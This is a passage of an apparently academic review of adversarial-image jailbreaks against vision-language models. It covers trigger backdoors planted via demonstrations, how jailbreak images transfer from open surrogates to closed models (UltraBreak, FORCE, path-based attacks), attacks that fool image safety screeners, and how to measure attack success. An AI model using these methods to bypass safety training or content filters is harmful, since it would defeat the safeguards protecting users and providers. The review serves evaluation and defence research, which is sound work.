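In AnyDoor, the model only had to answer harmless questions with one short string that the attacker had fixed in advance. The result looks like a failure of safety training because the default string is a violent threat. Answering a harmful request would take more, since the model would have to stop refusing and then write a relevant answer that the attacker does not already have. An image can stop a model from refusing without making its answers relevant, as the hostile but useless replies from MiniGPT-4 showed. Visual Memory Injection comes a little closer to defeating safety training, because developers often train chatbots to avoid telling people how to vote, but the attacker still supplies the whole message.

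An attacker could probably adapt AnyDoor's objective to make a model comply with harmful requests only when they contain the trigger. The first loss would reward the start of a helpful reply when the trigger is present, and the second would reward a refusal when it is missing. White-box attacks already achieve the first part on LLaVA-1.5. The second part may be harder, because the same image would have to weaken refusal for one request and leave it intact for a nearly identical one. Lu and colleagues did not test this adaptation.

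Nobody seems to have published a direct test in which demonstrations containing a trigger jailbreak a safety-trained VLM. The case rests on three separate findings. Harmful demonstrations make current VLMs comply more often, demonstrations can teach text models to produce a particular label or line of code when a trigger appears, and training can give VLMs a jailbreak that a trigger activates. These findings make the attack plausible, but they don't show whether a VLM would learn from a handful of examples to comply only when the trigger is present.

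This may not work. To plant the rule, the prompt would need examples in which the assistant answers harmful requests that carry the mark and refuses those that don't. In the earlier tests on GPT-5.4, benign examples only partly cancelled the effect of harmful ones, so a prompt meant to plant a backdoor might make the model more compliant in general, which a tester could notice. A clear mark might prevent this by making the two kinds of example easy to distinguish. An experiment could settle the question by sending the same harmful requests with and without the mark, both after marked examples and after the same examples with the mark removed.

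## Whether altered images work on models the attacker cannot inspect

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main assistants private, so an attacker has to compute the image on an open surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the closed one. Images from ordinary gradient attacks have mostly failed to transfer. Newer attacks do transfer between open models, but there is still little evidence that they jailbreak the strongest closed models.

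### Forty models and almost no transfer

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest test, described in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of them newly built, with different vision encoders, language models and training data. They optimized each image to make replies that were both harmful and useful likely across a set of requests, and they could set every colour value to any of its 256 levels. Claude 3 Opus then scored whether the replies were both harmful and helpful, which is stricter than looking for hostile text.

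Every image jailbroke the model it was computed on, and safety training in the language model did not slow the attack. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the original.

Attackers often try to address this problem by computing one perturbation against several surrogates at once, expecting that whatever works on all of them will exploit a common weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Computing an image against eight models also took about as many steps as against one.

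That speed suggests that the images were far too loosely constrained. A 512×512 image has 786,432 colour values. In the earlier linear example, each surrogate would add one condition on the weighted sum of the changes, so eight surrogates would leave nearly all the choices open. Almost any solution would work on each of the eight models but have no effect on a ninth with unrelated weights. By comparison, the best-known transferable text attack chose only about 20 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and suggest that tighter constraints on the image might help more than extra surrogates.

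### When the models are near-identical

In one experiment, an altered image did transfer between nearly identical models. Four VLMs started from the same encoder, language model and randomly initialised connector, and differed only in that three had extra training data. An image computed on the model without the extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model.

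Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. An image that scored 87.5% on a VLM after one pass through its training data scored about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% for the three-pass model with no attack. However, attacks that used eight models closely related to the target as surrogates came close to the maximum success rate on most targets.

Developers can train the connector and language model together from the start, or train the connector alone first. In the most informative result, images computed on a model trained the first way never worked on an otherwise identical model trained the second way, even with eight surrogates. Training the connector alone first gives it a different starting point for the joint training. How a model passes visual information to its language model therefore seems to matter more than which encoder or language model it contains.

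These exceptions matter to a company that lightly retrains an open model, because an attacker can download a model very similar to the company's. They are little help to someone attacking GPT or Claude, since no near-identical open model exists for either.

### Why the images fail

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general argument in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two models can compute the same answers while storing information differently. Suppose one model stores (brightness, size), another stores (size, brightness), and both compute the same score from brightness. Brightening the photograph raises both scores equally, but adding 2 to the first stored number in each model raises only the first model's score.

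More generally, suppose the second model's internal vectors are a randomly rotated version of the first model's, with H entries each. Gupta and colleagues prove that for the best attack on the first model's vectors:

effect on second model ÷ effect on first model = cos θ, with an average size of about √(2/(πH))

Here θ is the angle between the direction that matters in the first model and the same direction after the rotation. If the direction has 4,096 entries, the average size of the effect on the second model is about 1.2% of that on the first, and the effect is as likely to push the second model towards refusal as towards compliance.

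They argue that VLMs share text as an input, whereas an image acts more like a direct change to the internal vectors. To test the claim about text, they computed text suffixes on pairs of VLMs and tried them on 14 others with no image. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher when the models shared a language model. They also found that image jailbreaks could transfer when the connectors' outputs were closely aligned, which fits the earlier exceptions.

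The proof does not fully cover image attacks, because the attacker changes pixels, and every model receives the same pixels. Pixel changes did transfer in Gupta and colleagues' tests on ten image classifiers. The argument applies to a jailbreak image only if the image works by producing an arbitrary change that one model's connector happens to pass on to its language model. An image altered to appear to show something else should still transfer, since VLMs learn to interpret the content of pictures in similar ways.

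Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found in *FORCE* that small changes to the pixels or to the model's weights broke an attack that had worked almost perfectly on LLaVA-1.5. The longer they optimized the image, the more the attack depended on fine visual detail, which carries little of a picture's meaning. An image that fails after a minor change in the weights will almost certainly fail on a different model.

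### UltraBreak's reply

If overfitting is the problem, constraining the image should help. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built the UltraBreak attack on this idea in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They repeatedly move, rotate and resize the image while computing it, so only patterns that survive these changes can lower the loss. They also penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting images contain shapes that look like letters.

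These constraints make the search harder because the loss now varies sharply between nearby images. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the usual objective, which rewards only the exact words of the target text. If the target were the harmless caption "a large dog", a model about to write "a big dog" would get no credit for "big". UltraBreak compares the words' vectors instead, so "big" gets nearly as much credit as "large". In their plots, this made the loss much smoother.

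UltraBreak uses a visible pattern that starts from random noise, sits on a blank background and doesn't have to resemble a photograph. The attack also adds fixed wording to every request to push the model towards complying, so it is important to separate the effect of the image from that of the text.

Cui and colleagues computed one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on five other open models. Average success rose from 40.6% with no attack to 71.1% on SafeBench, from 6.0% to 52.2% on AdvBench and from 35.1% to 58.5% on MM-SafetyBench, which are standard sets of harmful requests. They also used Qwen2-VL-7B to recompute two earlier attacks, Qi's hateful-text image and the joint attack of 2024. These reached 5.6% and 5.2% on AdvBench, no better than no attack, so the older finding also holds on newer models.

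The ablation, in which they removed parts of the attack, covers four of the five target models. These are the SafeBench results:

| Target model | No attack | Added wording, no image | Added wording, image without constraints | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 49.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 27.3% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
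| GLM-4.1V-9B | 46.0% | 7.6% | 47.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 40.9% | 40.8% | 52.0% | 71.8% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording alone did better than the full attack, so the image contributed nothing. The model answered 80.3% of the requests before any attack, which makes it almost useless for testing a jailbreak, but its 88.3% still counts towards UltraBreak's average. Excluding this model strengthens the case for the image, because the average for the other three rises from 24% with the wording alone to 66% with the full attack.

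The image's apparent effect on GLM-4.1V depends on the baseline. Success was 58 points higher with the image than with the added wording alone, but that wording had made the model much stricter. The image without constraints brought success back to roughly the no-attack rate, and the constraints added 18 points. The ablation has no run with a blank or random picture, so part of the remaining difference may come from having any image in the prompt.

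AdvBench gives cleaner evidence because the models refused nearly all of its requests when given the wording alone. Qwen2.5-VL complied with 0.4% of requests with the wording alone, 2.3% with the unconstrained image and 35.8% with the full attack. For GLM-4.1V, from a different developer, the rates were 2.1%, 9.4% and 30.0%. These gains are hard to explain unless the pattern in the image transfers, at least between open models of this size.

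FigStep, an older attack that writes the request into a picture as readable text, needs no gradients. It averaged 66.5% on the same SafeBench targets, only 4.5 points below UltraBreak, but it requires a new picture for every request, whereas UltraBreak uses one image for all of them. UltraBreak's image contains letter-like shapes, so it may transfer because the models partly read it.

The closed-model results are much weaker. On a set that excluded the most harmful requests, the success rate averaged 32.3% across three models, compared with 20.0% with no attack. The rate rose from 26.0% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28.0% to 42.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6.0% to 16.0% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are small, cheap models, the percentages suggest only about 50 requests for each, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the image from that of the added wording. The effect disappeared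 on stronger models. GPT-5 complied with 26% of requests under attack and 24% without, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20% under attack and 30% without.

Cui and colleagues suspect that their surrogate was too small. Larger targets were harder to attack, and larger surrogates generally produced images that transferred better, but the team compared only two surrogate sizes, 2 and 7 billion parameters. Better safety training in the frontier models would also explain the result.

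### Images made for a single request

Other attacks compute a new image for each request, which is easier than finding one image that works for all of them. In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) start with a picture generated from the harmful request. They train small networks to split CLIP's vectors into a part that pictures and text share (roughly the meaning) and a remainder. Then they alter the picture by at most 8/255 to move its meaning towards that of several paraphrases of the request.

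The attack succeeded on 52.3% of requests to GPT-4o, 68.9% to Gemini and 35.7% to Baidu's ERNIE, as judged by GPT-4. The average was 52.3%, against 49.4% for the best rival attack. Each comparison used about 40 requests, so that lead amounts to roughly one request per model. There is no rate for the unaltered picture on the commercial models.

Li and colleagues did run this control on MiniGPT-4. The unaltered picture succeeded 45% of the time, the picture with random noise 46% and the full attack 60%. The unaltered picture alone therefore achieved three quarters of the full attack's success rate. When they replaced CLIP with another encoder, SigLIP, the attack succeeded only 50% of the time, so most of the remaining gain may depend on using an encoder similar to the target's. If GPT-4o behaves at all like MiniGPT-4, the 52.3% success rate on it is due more to the generated pictures than to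 the perturbations.

Lin and colleagues used their diagnosis to develop FORCE, which is meant to make the altered image rely less on fine detail and on the model's early layers. Across three older open targets and three sets of requests, it beat an ordinary gradient attack by between 0.5 and 11 percentage points. On LLaVA-1.6, it raised success on AdvBench from 35.2% to 43.8%. These rates allow for many attempts, averaging up to 79 queries per request, and the main comparison is with another attack. A target as permissive as LLaVA-1.6 would yield many successes over that many attempts even with an unaltered image.

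FORCE looks far stronger in a later test. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed images on Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on two newer models from other developers. FORCE succeeded on 66.1% of requests to InternVL3.5-8B and 74.6% to Gemma-3-12B, which complied with only about 5% of the plain text requests. The researchers' own method reached 70.0% and 78.6%.

That method begins with two images that jailbreak the surrogate and computes a curved path between them. On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled along the curve worked, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line. To find the images on the curve that are likely to transfer, Zhang and colleagues train two small classifiers for each target. One predicts whether the target will answer, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful.

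These classifiers are trained on the target's own responses to earlier jailbreak images, so the attacker must first send the target many attacks. This requires no access to the weights, but the provider might notice and block the queries. The responses also give the attack information that a true surrogate attack lacks. Removing either classifier lowered success on the two open targets to between 39% and 56%.

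If these numbers are right, they are the best evidence against the sceptics, because FORCE used no feedback from the targets and still transferred well. But some of them are strange. Both methods succeeded more often on Gemma than on the surrogate, the model their images were computed for. Removing the path cut the new method's success on the surrogate from 74.6% to 28.7%, although each path starts and ends at images that already jailbreak that model. A replication with unaltered pictures as a control would be more useful than another improvement in the success rate.

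Zhang and colleagues also computed a universal image, which is closer to what Schaeffer and colleagues tried. It worked for 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL-8B and 22 of the same 40 on InternVL3.5-8B. If InternVL normally answers about 5% of such requests, as it did with the plain text requests, it would answer only about 2 of the 40 without the attack.

On closed models, the path method succeeded on 41.9% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1% to Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep. There is no reported success rate without an attack for either model, and FigStep's rate cannot serve as that baseline because models may refuse a picture of a written request more often than the request itself. The requests also include financial, legal and health advice, which a model may properly give. GPT-5.6's answers counted as successful attacks for 59.8% of the financial requests but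 only 20.6% of those about illegal activity. The latter is still well above FigStep's 4.5%, so it would be worth measuring a no-attack baseline.

### Misdescription transfers far better

Getting a closed model to misdescribe a picture is much easier. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces O-Attack, which alters a photograph by up to 16/255 so that several CLIP encoders represent it like a different picture. A model might then describe a photograph of a beach as a street market. O-Attack's average success rate across ten commercial models was 77.1%, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. The best earlier method averaged 65.5%.

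The scoring is fairly generous, since a description counts as a success if a judge rates its similarity to a description of the target picture above 0.5 out of 1. But the altered images also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about the photographs, from an average of 60.7% to 16.1% across six of the models. Smaller changes worked less often, with an average success rate on six models of 47.7% at 8/255 and 81.4% at 16/255.

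O-Attack can also defeat a safety check that asks a model whether pictures contain illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. This is a real problem for a company that uses such a model to screen uploads. However, the attack only makes the model misjudge a picture and does not make it do anything it would normally refuse.

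This difference probably explains why one attack transfers well and the other transfers poorly. Models trained on similar captions learn similar representations of what a picture shows, and Nie and colleagues found that CLIP's late layers arrange pictures in much the same way as the encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Gupta and colleagues' argument requires this kind of alignment. Refusal, however, depends on each model's own safety training, and two developers' models need not represent it along the same internal direction.

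An attacker who can make a model misdescribe images could try to jailbreak it by altering a harmless photograph so that the model interprets it as a forbidden picture. This has the same limit as encoder matching, because a model that refuses the forbidden picture should also refuse the altered photograph.

A competition on driving models supports the view that visible content transfers best. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams altered camera images and questions to make the models answer wrongly. The team that led the first phase finished fifth in the second, which added a hidden model. The winners of the second phase put stray characters into the images and blurred parts of them. The rankings may also have shifted because the scenes changed, and none of the tasks involved refusal.

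### Which closed models researchers have tested

| Attack | Goal | Closed models | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak (Cui and colleagues) | Compliance | GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku | 32.3% on average | 20.0% with no attack |
| UltraBreak | Compliance | GPT-5; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26%; 20% | 24%; 30% with no attack |
| Text-anchored perturbation (Li and colleagues) | Compliance | GPT-4o, Gemini, ERNIE | 52.3% on average | 49.4% for the best rival attack |
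| Jailbreak Connectivity (Zhang and colleagues) | Compliance | GPT-5.6; Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9%; 47.1% | 17.3%; 19.7% with FigStep |
| O-Attack (Nie and colleagues) | Misdescription | Ten commercial models | 77.1% on average | 65.5% for the best earlier method |

The newest models in these jailbreak tests are GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Zhang and colleagues attacked in September and October 2026. They used OpenAI's newer GPT-6 only as a judge. The newest Claude model tested was Sonnet 4.5, on which UltraBreak did worse than no attack. In the tests of harmful demonstrations, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also given images made on surrogate models, but the demonstrated answers may explain why those attacks succeeded. All three developers have since released stronger models, and none of these studies shows how those models respond to the attacks.

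### What survives of the sceptics' case

An image from an ordinary gradient attack still rarely jailbreaks a model unless the surrogate is closely related to it, and even researchers trying to improve transfer start from that result. UltraBreak's constraints helped on every target in its ablation, which supports the guess that the images are usually optimized with too few constraints.

The broader suggestion that VLMs may be more robust to transfer attacks than text models and image classifiers now looks too optimistic for open models, because UltraBreak's results on AdvBench are hard to reconcile with it. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transfer was impossible, and they said that better optimisation might change their findings.

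It is unclear whether altered images work on frontier closed models. The only jailbreak results with a no-attack comparison, on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, support doubts that they do. The only large effect, on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was measured without that comparison, and the attack relied on feedback from the target model.

One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would compute a single image using only open models, without querying the target, and then send several hundred new and clearly harmful requests to current closed models. They would test each request with no image, with the unaltered starting picture, with the same picture after random changes of equal size, and with the computed image, keeping the wording and number of attempts the same. If the computed image did no better than the randomly changed one, the sceptics would be right about that attack on those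 models, even if the raw success rate were high.

Repeating this with surrogates from a few billion parameters up to the largest open VLMs would test the explanation that UltraBreak's surrogate was too small. If the gap between the computed image and the random changes widened as surrogates got larger, closed models would probably become easier to attack, because open models keep getting larger. If the gap stayed near zero at every size, the obstacle would more likely be differences in safety training or in how each model connects images to language.

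## How much of the measured success is due to the attack

An attack success rate includes any requests that the model would have answered without the attack. The attack's effect is that rate minus the rate without the attack, measured with the same model, requests, judge and number of attempts.

### Controls for images and demonstrations

A single "no attack" run is rarely enough to isolate the attack's effect, because attaching a perturbed image changes several things at once. The invented rates below show how a study could separate the effects of these changes.

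| Condition | Success | What the rise from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 10% | |
| Request with an unrelated photograph | 16% | Having any image in the prompt |
| Same photograph with random noise | 19% | Disturbing the pixels |
| Same photograph with the computed perturbation | 40% | The particular pattern the attacker computed |

The computed pattern accounts for only 21 of the 30 points between the first and last rows. If the attacker starts from a picture related to the request, the second row should use that picture, since the picture alone may weaken refusals.

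Random noise used as a control has to be as large as the adversarial perturbation, and giving both the same budget does not guarantee this. With a budget of 16/255, noise drawn evenly from −16 to +16 levels changes each colour value by about 8 levels on average, whereas gradient attacks often change values by the full 16. Shuffling the attacker's changes among the pixels would keep their sizes but destroy the pattern. A stricter control would be a perturbation of the same size computed for a harmless target, such as a caption, because a structured pattern may affect a model differently from noise even if it is unrelated to refusal.

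Noise alone can also have an effect. According to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), many VLMs were trained on images without added noise, which left them vulnerable even to slight random noise.

Separating the effect of harmful examples from the effect of perturbed images takes four runs: harmful or harmless examples, each with perturbed or clean images, and the same final request in all four. The harmless examples should be ordinary questions with ordinary answers, because examples of refusals would make the model more likely to refuse. If perturbed images make harmful examples more persuasive, the perturbation should raise the success rate more with harmful examples than with harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues report no run with harmful examples and clean images, so their results can't show whether it does.

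When an attack hides the request in a picture, the natural control is the same trick in text. Azulay and colleagues ran several such comparisons, and the image version did not always succeed more often. Besides their picture cipher, they tested riddles whose answers supply the forbidden words. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture riddles succeeded on 13.8% of requests and the text riddles on 39.6%. The text riddles also succeeded more often on the other four models with results for both. Because the riddle format works better without an image, the 13.8% is not good evidence of weak safety training on images. Part of the difference arose because models misunderstood the picture riddles more often.

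### Which requests count as harmful

The share of requests a model answers without an attack can vary by tens of percentage points depending on which requests are used. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no attack answered none of the AdvBench requests, 14.3% of the SafeBench requests and 33.5% of the MM-SafetyBench requests.

Some benchmark requests are not really forbidden. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, cite a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 readily answered. Another request asks whether the user's symptoms mean cancer but lists no symptoms, so no model could answer it properly. AdvBench is also repetitive, with 24 of its 520 requests asking for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that happens to work on that subject gets credit 24 times.

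Researchers also disagree about whether to include requests for legal, financial and health advice in their tests. SafeBench includes all three among its ten topics, but Cui and colleagues dropped them because models may differ in whether they treat such advice as harmful, which could make success rates misleadingly high. Zhang and colleagues kept all three in their tests of harmful demonstrations. If a model with no attack answers 5% of requests on each of the other seven topics and 60% on each of the three advice topics, its overall rate is 21.5% with the advice topics and 5% without them. Subtracting the no-attack rate removes much of this distortion but not all, because an attack cannot show any effect on requests that the model already answers.

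To avoid these problems, Souly and colleagues built their own set of 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all prohibit, such as violence and disinformation. They kept only requests that the providers' latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. The no-attack rate should therefore be low, at least on models with similar safety training.

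### Turning a reply into a score

The crudest way to judge an attack is to search the reply for stock phrases of refusal and count a success if there are none. This can greatly overstate success, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight attacks on three text models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model that followed Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies selected for one model, Vicuna, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

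The StrongREJECT score, from Souly and colleagues, measures whether a reply would be useful to the person asking. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2)/8

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. For a reply that does not refuse, with a specificity of 4 and a convincingness of 2, the score is:

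(1 − 0) × (4 + 2 − 2)/8 = 0.5

Many studies turn the score into a success or a failure at a threshold of 0.5. This reply scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as a success if the rule is "0.5 or more", but it would fail in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, which requires more than 0.5. The difference could matter quite often, because five of the 25 possible pairs of ratings give exactly 0.5, more than give any other score. One of the five is a specificity of 5 with a convincingness of 1, which would describe a reply that is detailed but nonsensical.

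To check the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from text models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.484, and the StrongREJECT judge by only 0.012. The classifier that Cui and colleagues later used for UltraBreak did about as well, at 0.013, which gives some support to their success rates. However, these are averages over many attacks, so a judge that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular kind of reply.

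A judge that makes the same mistakes with and without the attack distorts the difference between the two success rates less than the rates themselves. But the difference can be misleading when the attack changes the kind of reply the model gives. For example, if an image makes a model hostile and unhelpful, as some early perturbations did, a judge that looks for offensive language would give a higher score even if the model gave no more help than before.

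The measured effect of harmful demonstrations also depends on the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues put twenty of them before each request to Vicuna, success rose from 30% to 40% according to the phrase search and from 24% to 44% according to the StrongREJECT instructions. On Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B, the attack reached only 0% and 2% by the StrongREJECT measure. These results are far below the 87% reported for Vicuna in 2023 with ten demonstrations. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues ran Vicuna and Llama 2 with room for only 2,048 tokens, so some of the examples may not have fitted.

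### Repeated attempts and sampling error

An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with a control that gets the same number. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged and at an ordinary sampling temperature. The judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions counted at least one success for half of the requests, compared with none when each request was sent once. An attack that gets 100 attempts per request on this model would therefore have to succeed on more than 50% of these requests to show an effect.

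Some of the measured successes may be judging errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of miscounting at least one of 100 harmless replies.

Allowing more attempts per request can also widen the gap between two attacks' success rates. With one attempt, Azulay and colleagues' picture cipher succeeded on 15.1% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and the text cipher on 4.4%, a gap of 11 percentage points. With five attempts, the gap was 30 points. The one-attempt results are closer to what a single message would achieve, and the five-attempt results to what a persistent user would.

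Even with a perfect control, a small test can show a gap by chance. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, UltraBreak succeeded on 42% of requests, compared with 28% with no attack. Cui and colleagues do not state how many requests they sent, but the number is recoverable from the percentages. Every rate for Gemini and for Claude 3 Haiku is a whole, even number, as it would be with 50 requests. The rates for GPT-4.1 nano include 22.45%, 37.78% and 38.78%, which match 11 of 49, 17 of 45 and 19 of 49, so a few replies were probably missing. With 50 requests per condition, and treating the two samples as independent:

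standard error of the gap = √(0.42 × 0.58/50 + 0.28 × 0.72/50) ≈ 0.094

gap in standard errors = 0.14/0.094 ≈ 1.5

If the attack had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 14% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a 4-point drop to a 32-point rise. A test would need about 180 requests per condition to detect a true 14-point gap 80% of the time.

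A paired test might give a different answer. If both conditions used the same requests, as seems likely, only the requests whose outcome changed help to measure the attack's effect. UltraBreak had a net gain of seven successes. If seven requests switched to success and none switched back, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 1.6% of the time. If 14 switched to success and seven switched back, the figure would be about 19%. The published percentages fit both cases, so judging the strength of the evidence would require results for individual requests, which the paper does not give.

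Success also rose on the other two small closed models. Pooling all three gives a gap of about 12 points, or 2.4 standard errors, though this overstates the evidence if the models received the same requests. The attack as a whole probably had some effect on these models, but only the ablation on open models separated the image's effect from that of the added wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result favours the sceptics, with success falling from 30% with no attack to 20% under attack. If Cui and colleagues also used 50 requests for this model, the fall is only 1.2 standard errors, so it gives little reason to think the image made the model safer.

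### A controlled study of typographic and composite images

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) applied controls like these to attacks that need no gradients, including FigStep, a typographic attack, which relies on written text, and CS-DJ, a composite attack, which combines twelve tiles in a grid. Three tiles contain written parts of the request, and nine contain distracting pictures. Chen and colleagues sent all 313 StrongREJECT requests to five main models and counted scores of 0.5 or more as successes.

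| Model | Request alone | Request with an unrelated photograph | FigStep | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 60% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 73% | 84% |

The models would not have answered most of these requests without the attacks. But the first two columns do not isolate the effect of the image, because the attacks move the request from the text into the image and also change the accompanying text. FigStep's success rates also vary so much between models that a perturbation could outperform it on GPT-4o with only a few successes and do much worse than it on GLM.

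To find out which image properties affect success, Chen and colleagues compared pairs of conditions with identical wording. They measured each image's number of tiles, level of detail and similarity to the request, and recorded where its tiles came from. They attributed a difference in success to a property only if no other measured property had changed.

One of the larger differences was linked to white padding in the images rather than to any of these properties. Gemma answered 60% of requests with the original CS-DJ images, which place the distracting pictures on white backgrounds, but 41% with a version in which photographs from the same collection filled square tiles. White pixels made up 84% of the original images and 33% of the tiled version. The two versions also resized the pictures differently, so the padding may not be the whole cause of the 19-point gap.

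An audit also weakened the evidence that visual clutter distracts a model from safety. Success on Gemma rose from 16% to 62% when the grid grew from one tile to twelve, but the smaller grids had left out the tiles with the written request. Chen and colleagues then kept those tiles in every image and filled the other nine with one, three or nine different pictures. The success rates were 46%, 46% and 45%, so variety among the distracting pictures made no detectable difference, although the number of tiles might still matter.

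Only one effect met the study's standard for attribution to a single cause. In the tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, pictures were generated to match each request. Swapping them between requests lowered success by 11.9 percentage points, averaged over three replies per request, while leaving the number of tiles, level of detail and source of the pictures essentially unchanged. Most of the swapped pictures showed a different category of harm, which might have provoked refusals by itself, but swapping only within categories still lowered success by 9 percentage points.

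This is good evidence that the match between picture and request matters for that model, but it is less clear why. A matching picture may make the model more likely to comply, or a mismatched harmful picture may make it more likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues did not test harmless generated pictures, the control that would distinguish these explanations. The effect was not significant on the other four models. On a second set of 119 requests, Qwen's rate fell by 6 points, too little to distinguish from chance with so few requests.

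The size of the effects also depends on the judge. Success rates from two judges typically differed by about 0.10, and by as much as 0.18 in one condition. The disagreement varied between conditions, so it does not cancel out when one rate is subtracted from another. For the swapped pictures, the drop was 12 points with the first judge and 21 with the second. The published scores for FigStep on GPT-4o also include values such as 0.011, which the StrongREJECT formula cannot produce because its scores move in steps of 0.125. Some of these scores may therefore come from a different judge than the one named, though all of them are far below the threshold.

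In this study, Gemma answered 73% of requests when the nine distracting tiles contained pure noise, compared with 41% when they contained photographs. Pure noise is much stronger than a small change to a photograph, so this result does not show what noise within a perturbation budget would do, but it is a good reason to include a noise control. Claude's rate with noise tiles was 0%, but in the logs all 313 requests had returned either an empty response or a provider error, so the 0% is not evidence that the model itself resisted the attack.

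Chen and colleagues left gradient-based images out of their controlled tests, so their results don't show how well perturbation attacks work, but their method would still be useful for testing them. A perturbed image and its control should go through the same resizing, padding and file compression, because an accidental difference in these steps could affect the results as much as the perturbation does. Each request also needs several replies, because in one of their comparisons a 7-point difference that looked significant with one reply per request shrank to 1 point with three. They estimate that reliably detecting a true effect of 6 points would take 830 paired requests, whereas several of the perturbation tests on closed models used 40 or 50.

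## Whether defences hold without making the model less useful

A low attack success rate is useful only if the defended model still answers ordinary questions. Some researchers think developers must train robustness into the model, because a check added afterwards leaves the underlying weakness in place. Others think run-time checks, which operate while the model is in use, are enough. These are much cheaper because they don't require retraining, and a company can often add them to a model it did not build. Chen and colleagues distinguish defences that change the prompt from defences that evaluate the reply, but some newer defences change the model's internal vectors instead.

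### Training on altered images

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. In simplified notation:

choose the weights to minimise the average of [the highest loss(correct answer given x + δ) that any δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε can cause]

For each training image, the developers run an attack to find the changes that most increase the model's error, then adjust the weights so that those changes cause less error. In the earlier linear example, this would mean shrinking the weights on individual pixels. Running a small attack at every step makes training slower.

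Most work on VLMs has applied adversarial training only to the vision encoder. Jain and colleagues point out that encoders often inherit weaknesses from their original training and pass distorted features to the rest of the model. FARE and Sim-CLIP, both from 2024, are versions of CLIP retrained on altered images. Their developers kept the new vectors close to CLIP's so that either encoder can be put into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

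Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 around an encoder that other researchers had trained on altered images with web captions. For another version, they also adversarially trained the connector and the language model. The table gives visual question-answering accuracy and caption scores, first with ordinary images and then under their strongest attack at 8/255. The caption score measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

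| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.6% | 0% | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% | 87.6 | 13.0 |
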